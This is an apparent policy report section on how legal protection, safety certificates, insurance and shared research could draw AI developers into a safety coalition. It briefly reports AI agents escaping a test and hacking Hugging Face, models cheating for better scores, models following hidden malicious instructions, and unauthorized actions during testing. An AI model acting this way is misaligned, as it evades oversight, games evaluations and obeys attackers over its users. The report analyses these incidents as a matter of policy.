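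The usual reply is that protection can be conditional, rebuttable and revocable. Whether that is enough depends on the numbers. Suppose a certified developer is considering a precaution that costs c and would reduce its expected damages by d under ordinary law. Protection leaves it facing only a share q of those damages. If it skips the precaution, there is also a chance r that it loses its certificate, which is worth V. It will take the precaution if

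c < qd + rV

For example, let the precaution cost $2 million and reduce expected damages by $10 million, and let the certificate be worth $5 million.

| Protection | q | r | Value of the precaution to the developer | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | $10 million | Yes |
| Complete and permanent | 0% | 0% | $0 | No |
| Complete but revocable | 0% | 30% | $1.5 million | No |
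| Rebuttable but permanent | 40% | 0% | $4 million | Yes |
| Barely rebuttable and revocable | 10% | 30% | $2.5 million | Yes |

Revocation therefore works only if somebody is likely to notice the carelessness. The original bill was weak here because a certificate protected the developer until the certifier withdrew it, though certifiers did have to plan for incident reports and for recertification after major updates. Opponents gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its protection even if the certifier had already begun decertification.

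Protection could instead end automatically when a developer learns of a serious fault and doesn't report it. In the car example, the developer would have lost its protection because of the memo, whether or not the certifier knew about it. Developers would also have a reason to report faults promptly. But they might write fewer memos, so the condition would also have to cover faults they should have found with regular testing.

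Such conditions make the objection much weaker, but they also make the protection less valuable to a holdout. Even the original bill's protection, which the committee called "near total immunity", attracted little industry support. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the committee listed no AI developer as a supporter. The groups objected to unclear criteria and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. They may also have thought that developers were unlikely to lose many lawsuits anyway.

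Developers may soon have to undergo audits whether or not they get anything in return. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would require annual outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. A draft federal bill would require audits twice a year by licensed verification organizations. If every large developer must pass the same audit, passing it can't earn coalition members special treatment.

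A coalition would then have to reserve legal protection for developers that do more than the law requires. An earlier version of SB 813 would have made this easier, because it provided for an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The legislature removed that standard in August 2026, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

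## Safety certificates and business customers

A safety audit may do more for a developer's sales than for its defense in court. A business that buys access to an AI model can't see how careful the developer was, so a developer that spends heavily on precautions may lose the sale to a cheaper rival that doesn't. A certificate from an outside body could prevent this if buyers have good reason to believe it.

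### When a certificate is informative

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals a quality of whoever takes it, because those without that quality would find it too difficult or expensive. Michael Spence developed the theory in the 1970s, using the example of education as a signal of ability. A safety certificate is a signal only if careless firms find it harder or more expensive to obtain than careful firms do.

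Suppose a careful firm and a careless firm sell similar models. Buyers would pay $100 for the careful firm's model and $60 for the other if they could tell them apart. They can't, so they pay the average, $80, for either. Then an outside body offers a certificate with a strict standard. Earning it would cost the careful firm $10 per sale, mainly for the audit, and the careless firm $50, because it would have to fix its model first. Under a lax standard, the certificate would cost the careful firm $2 and the careless firm $5.

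| Price per sale minus the cost of certifying | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate exists | $80 | $80 |
| Strict standard, firm certifies | $90 | $50 |
| Strict standard, firm doesn't certify | $60 | $60 |
| Lax standard, both firms certify | $78 | $75 |
| Lax standard, firm is the only one not to certify | $60 | $60 |

With the strict standard, only the careful firm certifies, and buyers can rely on the mark. With the lax standard, both firms certify, so buyers learn nothing from the mark and go back to paying $80. Both firms earn less than they did before the certificate existed, but neither will give up the certificate because buyers would assume a firm without the mark was the careless one. A lax certificate can therefore attract a holdout without making it safer.

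A safety coalition would want the careless firm to spend the $50 to become careful, but the $40 difference in price is too small to justify it. If buyers paid a premium of more than $50, both firms would certify under the strict standard too. A mark that every developer holds may therefore be a success or worthless, and buyers can tell which only by reading the standard.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports an experiment on hidden quality, in which participants decided whether to rely on AI systems from a pool that included bad ones, or "lemons". They used AI too much when lemons were common and too little when they were rare. Partial disclosure steered them away from the lemons, which suggests that even imperfect information helps. With full disclosure, they still used AI less than would have been best for them. The experiment concerned consumers and the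 quality of the systems' work, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies would respond to a safety mark.

### What the existing schemes check

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are the three main kinds of certificate or audit report that business customers already come across, and the assessed company pays for all of them. There are also public ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit publishes whether or not the companies want a grade. The table uses the example of an AI agent that a hostile email can trick into sending out customers' files.

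| Scheme | Subject | What the assessor would look at |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Data security | Whether the company's controls on access to the files worked |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes | Whether the company assessed the risk, put someone in charge of it and responded to problems |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Whether testers can trick the agent, as well as the company's controls |
| AI Safety Index | The developer's overall conduct | Whether such an incident is known, and how the company handled it |

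SOC 2 is the narrowest of the certificates. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 report for the year to June 2026 that covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. A developer could pass on all four even if its model would help someone plan an attack.

Private certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, and a second standard from 2025 sets requirements for those bodies. The Center for European Policy Analysis calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's first global trust mark but notes that it doesn't guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent misuse of Claude. A company could follow an orderly, well-documented process and still accept a large danger.

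AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. It has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for help with certification. Auditors review a company's controls every year, and technical testing is done at least every quarter. A careless firm would find it harder to pass these tests without changing its product, and a certified firm has to keep passing them. The auditing firm Schellman, which also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, presents the two standards as complements.

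AIUC-1 certification may not be independent, because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. It earns more if more companies pass, though claims on its policies would give it a reason to be strict. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated paid them.

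### Who holds a certificate and who scores well

The next table combines CEPA's examples of ISO/IEC 42001 holders with the Index's grades from July 2026. A company that CEPA doesn't name may still have a certificate. The Index's existential safety grade covers a developer's plans and research for keeping control of highly advanced AI.

| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | Overall grade | Existential safety |
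|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Certified | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Certified | C | D+ |
| Google | Certified (Google Cloud) | C | D |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Certified for parts of their AI operations | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | Not named | D+ | F |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Not named | D− | F |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Not named | F | F |

Companies with a certificate did best in the Index, but even they got poor grades for existential safety. A certificate can also cover only a few products. Microsoft obtained its certificate for two, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists AIUC-1 among its credentials. Companies that announce an AIUC-1 certificate tend to sell finished agents, as Fieldguide (2026) does to accountants.

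Companies don't seem to lose their certificates after a serious incident. In October 2026, after its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page still displayed an ISO/IEC 42001 badge that covered its consumer and business products and models. The standard requires a company to respond to problems but doesn't require that there be none, so the certifier may not have made a mistake. But a certificate that companies can keep after such incidents is a poor way to punish a member for breaking a coalition's terms.

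Company-wide marks also hide differences between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. In one set, the best OpenAI model cheated to get a better score instead of completing the task in about 1% of cases, compared with 51% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 63% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another set, testers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was working on. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following them 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, while an open model from Nvidia did so 94% of the time. A buyer choosing between two Google models could learn much more from these results than from Google Cloud's certificate.

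One advantage of ratings is that a holdout can't avoid them by refusing to apply. For the Future of Life Institute's Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers. The institute says it wants to create reputational pressure to meet higher standards. Some of that pressure pushes companies directly toward joining coalitions, because a few indicators cover commitments such as the EU Code of Practice and the Seoul pledge.

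The pressure has had mixed results so far. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and it published a more detailed safety framework, but the Index links such updates to legal deadlines in the US and Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place. A developer that cared mainly about its rank risked little by weakening a pledge that its rivals were weakening too.

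Evidence from older industries is mixed on whether joining a scheme improves a firm's conduct. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that US facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, complied better with pollution rules and cut their emissions more than they would have without it. But in 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's own program, improved more slowly than other firms. A likely reason is that Responsible Care then had no outside audits and no penalties for members that did badly. ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 14001, requires an outside audit of a company's processes. However, nobody can yet measure a developer's contribution to catastrophic risk nearly as well as regulators can measure a factory's pollution.

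### What business customers ask for

The documents that developers prepare for buyers give some idea of what buyers want, and most of these documents concern data. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows whether eight products for businesses and other organizations are covered by SOC 2 and two ISO standards for information security and privacy. Six are covered by all three. The list has no column for ISO/IEC 42001 or for any test of dangerous capabilities. Customers can also use OpenAI's portal to start a security review and download the documents they need. The company probably wouldn't pay for these audits every year if customers didn't ask for the results.

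This is only one seller's practice, and some buyers may ask about safety in private questionnaires. Still, it suggests that sales routinely involve evidence of data protection but not evidence about catastrophic risk.

Other evidence of demand is mostly opinion. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Lisa Falzone of Athena Security predicted that a federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet thought participation could become an unofficial requirement. Both work for companies that sell security or compliance products. But AI companies do use certificates to sell. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* notes that certified companies can put the badge on their websites and in sales material, and the Cloud Security Alliance recognizes them in a public registry that buyers can consult.

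There seems to be no public figure for how much more a business would pay for a model with a safety certificate, but we can calculate how much the certificate would have to increase sales to offset delays. The developer in the earlier examples has $55 billion in annual revenue and loses $0.9 billion when a new model is 30 days late. If half its revenue comes from businesses, a certificate would have to raise sales to them by about 3% to make up for one such delay each year, or about 10% for three. Cautious customers such as banks and hospitals might provide a 3% increase. A 10% increase would require many ordinary companies to choose a certified model over a cheaper or more capable rival.

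*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but concedes that buyers may not care enough about it to change developers' behavior. It says certificates became important in other sectors when market conditions and public policy backed them. A bank's purchasing department could back them by refusing to consider any model without one. A single bank, like a government, would be tempted to exempt the best model, so the rule would be more believable if many banks adopted it.

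### How far customer demand reaches the developer

Even customers who care about safety may get less of it than they would jointly pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

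The game has four stages. The provider decides how much data to use for safety training, then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business can add safety training of its own, and finally they all compete for customers. For each unit a business sells, imperfect safety training adds a cost of

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's training data and k is the data the business adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to the particular task. The sizes of b and β determine how costly accidents are and how quickly more training prevents them.

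Tsoy finds that the businesses generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. A travel agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and also takes customers from its rivals, which adds to its own profit but not to the industry's. For illustration, if there are five businesses, their products are fairly similar (0.8 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each business aims for about 1.9 times the level of safety training that would maximize the industry's profit.

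The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work helps every business, but it receives only part of the gain through fees. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges a subscription and gets half of each bargain, it uses only a quarter of the training data that would be best for the industry, as long as the businesses still do some safety training of their own. Together, the businesses would be willing to pay for more, but each one bargains separately.

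A frontier developer is in the provider's position, so competition among its customers doesn't ensure that it will invest enough. The businesses in Tsoy's model also already know how much safety training the provider has done when they bargain over the fee. Real customers usually don't, and a good certificate could give them some of that knowledge. It might therefore bring the real market closer to the one in the model, but even there the provider invests too little.

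A certificate that large customers insisted on would resemble the minimum safety standard that Tsoy also considers. In Tsoy's model, such a minimum never reduces total safety investment, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. In another model, described earlier, a low minimum could make a product less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining between firms. If Tsoy is right, a coalition could start with a modest standard and raise it later without reducing safety in the meantime.

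### Risks that customers don't pay to prevent

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk, and customers have much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes. A hospital notices when an AI model makes mistakes or exposes patients' records, and it bears much of the harm. If the same AI model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. The hospital's purchase also hardly changes that risk, since the developer will probably sell the model to others anyway.

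In the example with two firms, suppose customers pay $38 of the $40 premium for reliability and data protection and only $2 for a lower risk of catastrophe. A separate certificate for catastrophic risk that cost the careful firm $10 would attract nobody. A coalition could instead combine both subjects in one mark that costs $20. The careful firm would earn $80 per sale with the combined mark and $60 without a mark, so it would accept the tests for catastrophic risk to get the part its customers want.

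Somebody could weaken this plan by offering a narrower mark. A certificate for reliability and data protection alone would let the firm charge $98 and cost it $10, leaving $88, which is $8 more than it earns with the combined mark. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are already well established, so developers have alternatives to any new mark that demands more of them. AIUC-1 covers both reliability and some societal risks, but it is aimed more at companies that build or use agents than at those that train frontier models.

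The combined mark would therefore need support from someone who cares about the wider risk and can refuse to accept a narrower mark. Governments could do this when they buy models or approve auditors. For example, Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 for a pilot program in which independent organizations will assess AI systems against safety objectives set by the state. If those objectives included catastrophic risk, a developer could not get the state's approval by proving only that it protects customers' data.

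## Insurance premiums and coverage terms

An insurer has its own reason to insist on a strict safety standard, because it pays when a company it covers causes an accident. It could therefore reward members of a safety coalition with the money it expects to save on claims, without a subsidy.

Before deciding whether to cover an AI company and on what terms, underwriters now ask for bias tests, evaluation results and rules for human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Many also rely on simulations of how often the company's AI system makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* likens to an audit of the technology.

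The insurer works out the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. It adds a loading to cover its expenses, the capital it must hold against large claims, and its uncertainty about the estimate. A developer that meets a safety standard might get a lower premium, a higher limit (the most the policy will pay) or fewer exclusions (harms the policy doesn't cover).

### What a discount is worth

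Suppose a frontier developer buys $300 million of cover, and meeting a safety standard cuts its yearly chance of a claim from 1% to 0.6%. For simplicity, any claim uses up the whole limit, and the premium is the expected loss plus 50%.

| Per year | Without the standard | With the standard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3.0 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Loading | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |
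| **Premium** | **$4.5 million** | **$2.7 million** | **$1.8 million** |

Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.8 million every half hour, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The saving would pay for less than 1% of the 200-person safety program in the earlier examples, and a 30-day release delay would cost 500 times the amount saved.

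Real premiums for catastrophic AI risks would probably be much higher. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper, estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of such cover would cost about 6–10% of the limit. On $300 million, that is $18–30 million a year. A 40% discount would then save $7–12 million, which is still only two or three hours of Anthropic's revenue.

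A small AI vendor saves more in proportion to its revenue. A vendor with $10 million in revenue that buys $10 million of cover on the terms in the table would save $60,000 a year, or 0.6% of revenue. That is about a hundred times the share Anthropic would save, though $60,000 might not pay for the audit.

The vendor may care more about being able to get insurance at all. Large businesses rarely buy from an AI company that lacks general liability and cyber policies. Suppose a hospital offers the vendor a contract worth $1 million a year if it has insurance against AI errors. If insurers cover only certified vendors, the certificate is worth the $60,000 plus the profit on that contract.

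A frontier developer has a different problem. It can afford almost any premium, but nobody sells as much cover as it wants.

### The market in late 2026

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI under ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One form excludes both bodily injury and harms such as defamation, while another excludes only harms such as defamation, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, but they had put few into use. AIG, for example, told a state regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply the exclusions it had requested.

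For now, most cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. Another broker, Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. An insurer could waive them for customers of any developer that meets the coalition's standard. A bank would then have a reason to choose a member's model over a holdout's, and the member would gain sales as well as a cheaper policy. In the earlier example, a developer needed about 3% more business sales to make up for one 30-day delay a year. A waiver that brought in even a tenth of that increase would be worth far more than $1.8 million.

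Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover. Munich Re insures AI model errors for up to $50 million. Two startups, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which issues AIUC-1, have ties to Lloyd's of London, where groups of investors insure unusual risks. But some specialist policies apply only to a model the customer has declared, and only for its declared use. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

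The amounts on offer are small compared with what the largest developers might owe.

| Cover | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for AI model errors | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks, October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Point well beyond which insurers would probably refuse catastrophic AI risks | $500 million |
| Amount the largest AI companies would buy, according to Testudo | Billions |
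| Most that any one company in any industry can buy | About $20 billion |

OpenAI's figure comes from a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and it may be out of date. OpenAI was then considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for claims. Liberal.gr, a Greek news site that covered the same report, adds that the company had discussed creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives.

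Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, also says that cover on the scale the largest developers want doesn't exist.

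Those developers may not need insurance very badly. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could pay a $2 billion claim 65 times over. If a $2 billion policy were available at 8% of the limit, the company would pay $160 million a year to cover a loss it can already afford. A policy is more useful to such a company as evidence that an outsider has examined its risks, which may reassure investors and regulators. A holdout with similar reserves could cover its own losses and would give up only that evidence.

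### Losing cover after a breach

Policies usually last a year, so an insurer can raise the price or refuse to renew when a developer stops meeting the standard. It can also refuse to pay a claim. Answers on an application can become warranties, which are promises that may let the insurer deny cover if they are false. A developer that said a human approves every risky action could lose its cover after one of its agents acted without approval.

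Making coverage conditional on following the coalition's safety rules rewards compliance as well as participation, but the insurer may discover a breach only after an accident. To prevent accidents, the insurer would have to inspect the developer during the year and have the right to suspend the policy.

Another kind of insurance, directors-and-officers cover, protects executives personally when someone sues them over how they ran the company. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that it could help enforce the Accord. If a company's staff reported a safety problem internally and its leaders did nothing, an insurer could in some circumstances deny them this cover.

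That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but it could also discourage companies from joining the Accord, which requires signatories to have a team that produces such reports. A holdout might have no report for an insurer to use. Insurers could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same internal checks from every developer they cover.

### When insurance makes developers safer

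Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Its author works for AIUC, but the company did not fund the research.

The paper's answer depends first on how careless companies would be without insurance. Customers already push developers to fix everyday errors but not to prevent catastrophes, so according to the paper, insurers would probably do more good with catastrophic risks than with everyday ones. Rivals can also copy a developer's safety research for free, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

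Insurance could correct for a developer's overconfidence. In one example, an accident would cost the developer $2 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6%. The insurer knows the true chances, but the developer thinks they are a tenth as high. The loading is again 50%.

| Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Realistic developer | Optimistic developer |
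|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $8.0 million | $0.8 million |
| $300 million of cover, insurer ignores the precaution | $6.8 million | $0.7 million |
| $300 million of cover, insurer gives a discount | $8.6 million | $2.5 million |
| $2 billion of cover, insurer gives a discount | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |

The second row shows moral hazard, where the developer has less to lose and its premium doesn't reflect its care. With full cover and accurate pricing, the developer saves $12 million whatever it believes about the danger, so its optimism no longer matters. A small policy achieves much less because the developer still relies on its own judgment for the other $1.7 billion.

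Insurers also have to make an effort to learn about the risk and reduce it. The paper finds that they are more likely to do so under these conditions:

- **Large policies for a few companies.** Insurers pay much closer attention to limits above about $100 million, and inspecting five developers is cheaper than inspecting thousands of small businesses.
- **A specialized insurer.** It can employ its own engineers and build close ties with the industry.
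- **Little competition between insurers.** If an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can otherwise win that client with a lower premium.
- **Clear and strict liability.** The insurer then has to prevent harm to reduce claims, because it can't rely on legal arguments about blame.

Evidence from other industries partly supports this account. Some studies of pollution insurance found that it made catastrophic spills less likely, while others found that it increased routine pollution or reduced it only slightly. In a US study of car insurance, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Those drivers were already safer than average before they signed up, so a coalition's discount may mostly attract developers that are already relatively safe.

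### The case for a mandate and a mutual

Overconfident companies are the least likely to buy insurance, and insurers are reluctant to sell much catastrophe cover. The paper therefore argues that the law should require insurance, and compares a poor design with a better one.

| | Poor design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
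| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Captives | Allowed | Forbidden |

Under the poor design, insurers would compete by offering cheap policies and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The richest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), so no outsider would examine them.

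Under the better design, developers might be unable to find an insurer. The paper suggests that the government encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they failed to agree, the government could require existing insurers to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more than a mutual. A mutual returns its surplus to its members and can borrow their engineers. Each member also has a reason to watch the others, because it shares the cost of their accidents.

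US nuclear power has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant operators created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a safety body that inspects their plants. Operators must belong to the safety body to buy the mutual's coverage, and the inspections affect their premiums. Operators had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, so being insured did not prevent it. The government can also revoke an operator's license, and that threat supports the industry's own rules.

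An AI mutual could likewise admit only developers that belong to a safety coalition. If the law required developers to buy insurance, one that the mutual rejected could not legally operate unless another insurer covered it. Without that requirement, rejection would have little effect on a developer that can insure itself. If cover cost 10% of a $2 billion limit, or $200 million a year, a 40% discount would save only $80 million, less than a tenth of the cost of one 30-day delay. Nearly all the pressure to join would therefore come from the legal requirement.

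Five developers are also a small group to share a risk this large. Their premiums would bring in $1 billion a year, so a single full claim would use up two years of income. If they all trained their models in similar ways, one flaw could cause several claims at once. The mutual would need a lot of capital from its members, or a promise of government help, which might make the members less careful.

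### Where insurance pricing breaks down

No AI developer has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the proposed mandate would cover, so insurers have no past claims to learn from. Claims would also accumulate slowly. If five developers each had a 1% chance of a full claim per year, insurers would see one every 20 years on average. At 0.6%, they would see one every 33 years. Frontier models change within months, so insurers could never confirm the value of a safety standard from claims alone.

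Insurers can estimate risk by studying how an accident might happen. In 1981, researchers calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned study had estimated one in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. But insurers have done badly with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion.

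Even if insurers price the industry's total risk well, they may not be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect premiums to depend mostly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and sector. The paper accepts that this is a serious problem but replies that insurers can still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with a second login step. This would work for a coalition's simpler rules, such as security controls, but insurers would have little basis for offering a discount for "safer" training methods.

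Insurers also rely on accidents happening independently. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have $10 million of cover and a 1% yearly chance of a claim. If their accidents are unrelated, insurers can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and any fault affects them all at once, insurers will have no claims in most years, but about once a century they will have $10 billion in claims. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but the second requires much larger reserves. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that triggers thousands of claims.

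The worst accidents would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. In 2025 the paper considered it very plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt several AI startups, possibly including Anthropic. Anthropic's $131 billion has since made its bankruptcy from such a liability unlikely, but a larger disaster could still bankrupt it. If an accident that does $1 trillion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay only $2 million of that, so its premium reflects about 0.2% of the expected harm. It also has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $2 billion or $1 trillion. The paper's best answer is that precautions against the smaller catastrophe may also prevent the larger one.

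Liability insurance covers only what a developer legally owes. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid and a court holds only the criminal liable, the developer's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to demand better safeguards. Where liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, an insurer may also find it cheaper to help its client avoid blame than to require better safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers help companies hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covered every frontier developer could benefit from keeping standards low.

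The paper therefore recommends strict liability, under which developers pay for certain catastrophes however careful they were. This would expose developers to more lawsuits, whereas some lawmakers have considered giving legal protection to companies that pass a safety audit. A coalition that won such protection for its members would lower their premiums, but their insurers would then have less reason to inspect them.

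## Why shared safety research is a weak inducement

Insurance, chips and public contracts have to come from someone outside the coalition. Members can supply safety research themselves, and each new member adds its own findings to the pool. But research makes a poor reward for joining, for four reasons:

1. **Developers publish many of their findings.** The Frontier Model Forum puts safety practices on its public website and uses a private channel only for sensitive information, as its director Meserole (2026) told Congress.
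2. **Researchers change jobs.** Collin Burns, who briefly led CAISI in 2026, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. California law voids most non-compete agreements, so a developer there can rarely stop an employee from joining a rival.
3. **Good engineers can copy a method from a paper.** They need enough detail to rebuild it, but they don't need the original team.
4. **The coalition wants outsiders to use the method.** If a holdout's model refuses to help terrorists, everyone is safer, including the members.

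A coalition often can't withhold its safety research, and usually shouldn't even when it can. A developer that expects to get the research anyway has no reason to accept a constraint in exchange for it.

Some safety research does stay private. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies do much of their work on alignment testing (checking whether a model tries to do things its developer doesn't want) internally, and publish it late or not at all.

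### What membership adds to a published method

Suppose a new way to detect deception in a model is worth 100 units to a coalition member. An outsider that reads the paper gets only 80 because nobody helps it with the details, so joining would add just 20.

The coalition could make membership more valuable by delaying publication. An outsider loses 4 for each month of delay. The last column is based on the assumption that ten developers are outside the coalition.

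| Delay | Value to an outsider | Value that membership adds | Total time outsiders go without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 months | 68 | 32 | 30 months |
| 6 months | 56 | 44 | 60 months |
| 12 months | 32 | 68 | 120 months |

Delaying the release of a safety method to attract one holdout also withholds it from the other nine outsiders, some of which would never join. If the method prevents one serious accident per 1,000 months of use, a year's delay for all ten creates about a one in nine chance of at least one avoidable accident.

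Pooling several members' research helps, but not enough. In the earlier five-firm example, the constraint cost each firm 40, and an outsider gained 15 for every rival that was constrained. Suppose each member contributes one method and publishes it at once. The last holdout would gain 20 from each of the other four firms, or 80, but it would need 100 to join. The first firm to join would gain nothing, because there would be no other members to learn from.

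With a two-month delay, each method adds 28. The last holdout would then gain 112 and would join. But a potential second member would gain only 28, less than the 55 it would need to join. Shared research is therefore better at completing a coalition than at starting one.

These numbers also depend on the assumption that the holdout values safety research as much as the members do. A company that doubts its models are dangerous will place little value on a better way to detect danger, so the offer appeals most to developers that already take the risks seriously.

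### What a coalition can keep to itself

Members can share more than papers, and some of it is easier to keep from outsiders.

| What members share | Can they keep it from outsiders? | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and open tools | No, once they publish | Anthropic's release of its SHADE-Arena benchmark | Tests that any developer can run |
| Incident reports | Only for a while | AISI's account of 19 unauthorized actions by models in its tests | A public warning |
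| Evaluation sets and red-team data | Yes, unless they leak | The Virology Capability Test | A way to measure a dangerous skill |
| Money, computing power and staff time | Yes | The AI Safety Fund | Two rounds of research grants |
| Models for cross-testing | Yes, especially before release | The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic | Two public reports |

A coalition could keep incident reports private for a time, but their main purpose is to stop others from repeating a mistake. AISI published its account on 4 August 2026, the same day another tester disclosed further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Any developer could read about the incidents and check its own test environment. Developers may also have to report incidents to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident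 Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as a one-way flow, typically from industry to an authority within a fixed period. Once a law requires such reports, a coalition can't offer them as an exclusive benefit.

Evaluation sets are different because secrecy can make them more useful. If test questions are public, a model may have seen the answers in training, which makes its score less informative. But the owner can test a holdout's model without sharing the questions, and a coalition worried about biological weapons would want that model tested.

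Red-team data, which records attacks that worked, can be dangerous to publish. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review all its material before publication. A holdout might value red-team data highly, but if signing a pledge were enough to get it, the coalition could give working attacks to a company with poor security. The coalition also couldn't take the data back if the new member later broke the coalition's terms.

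### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models
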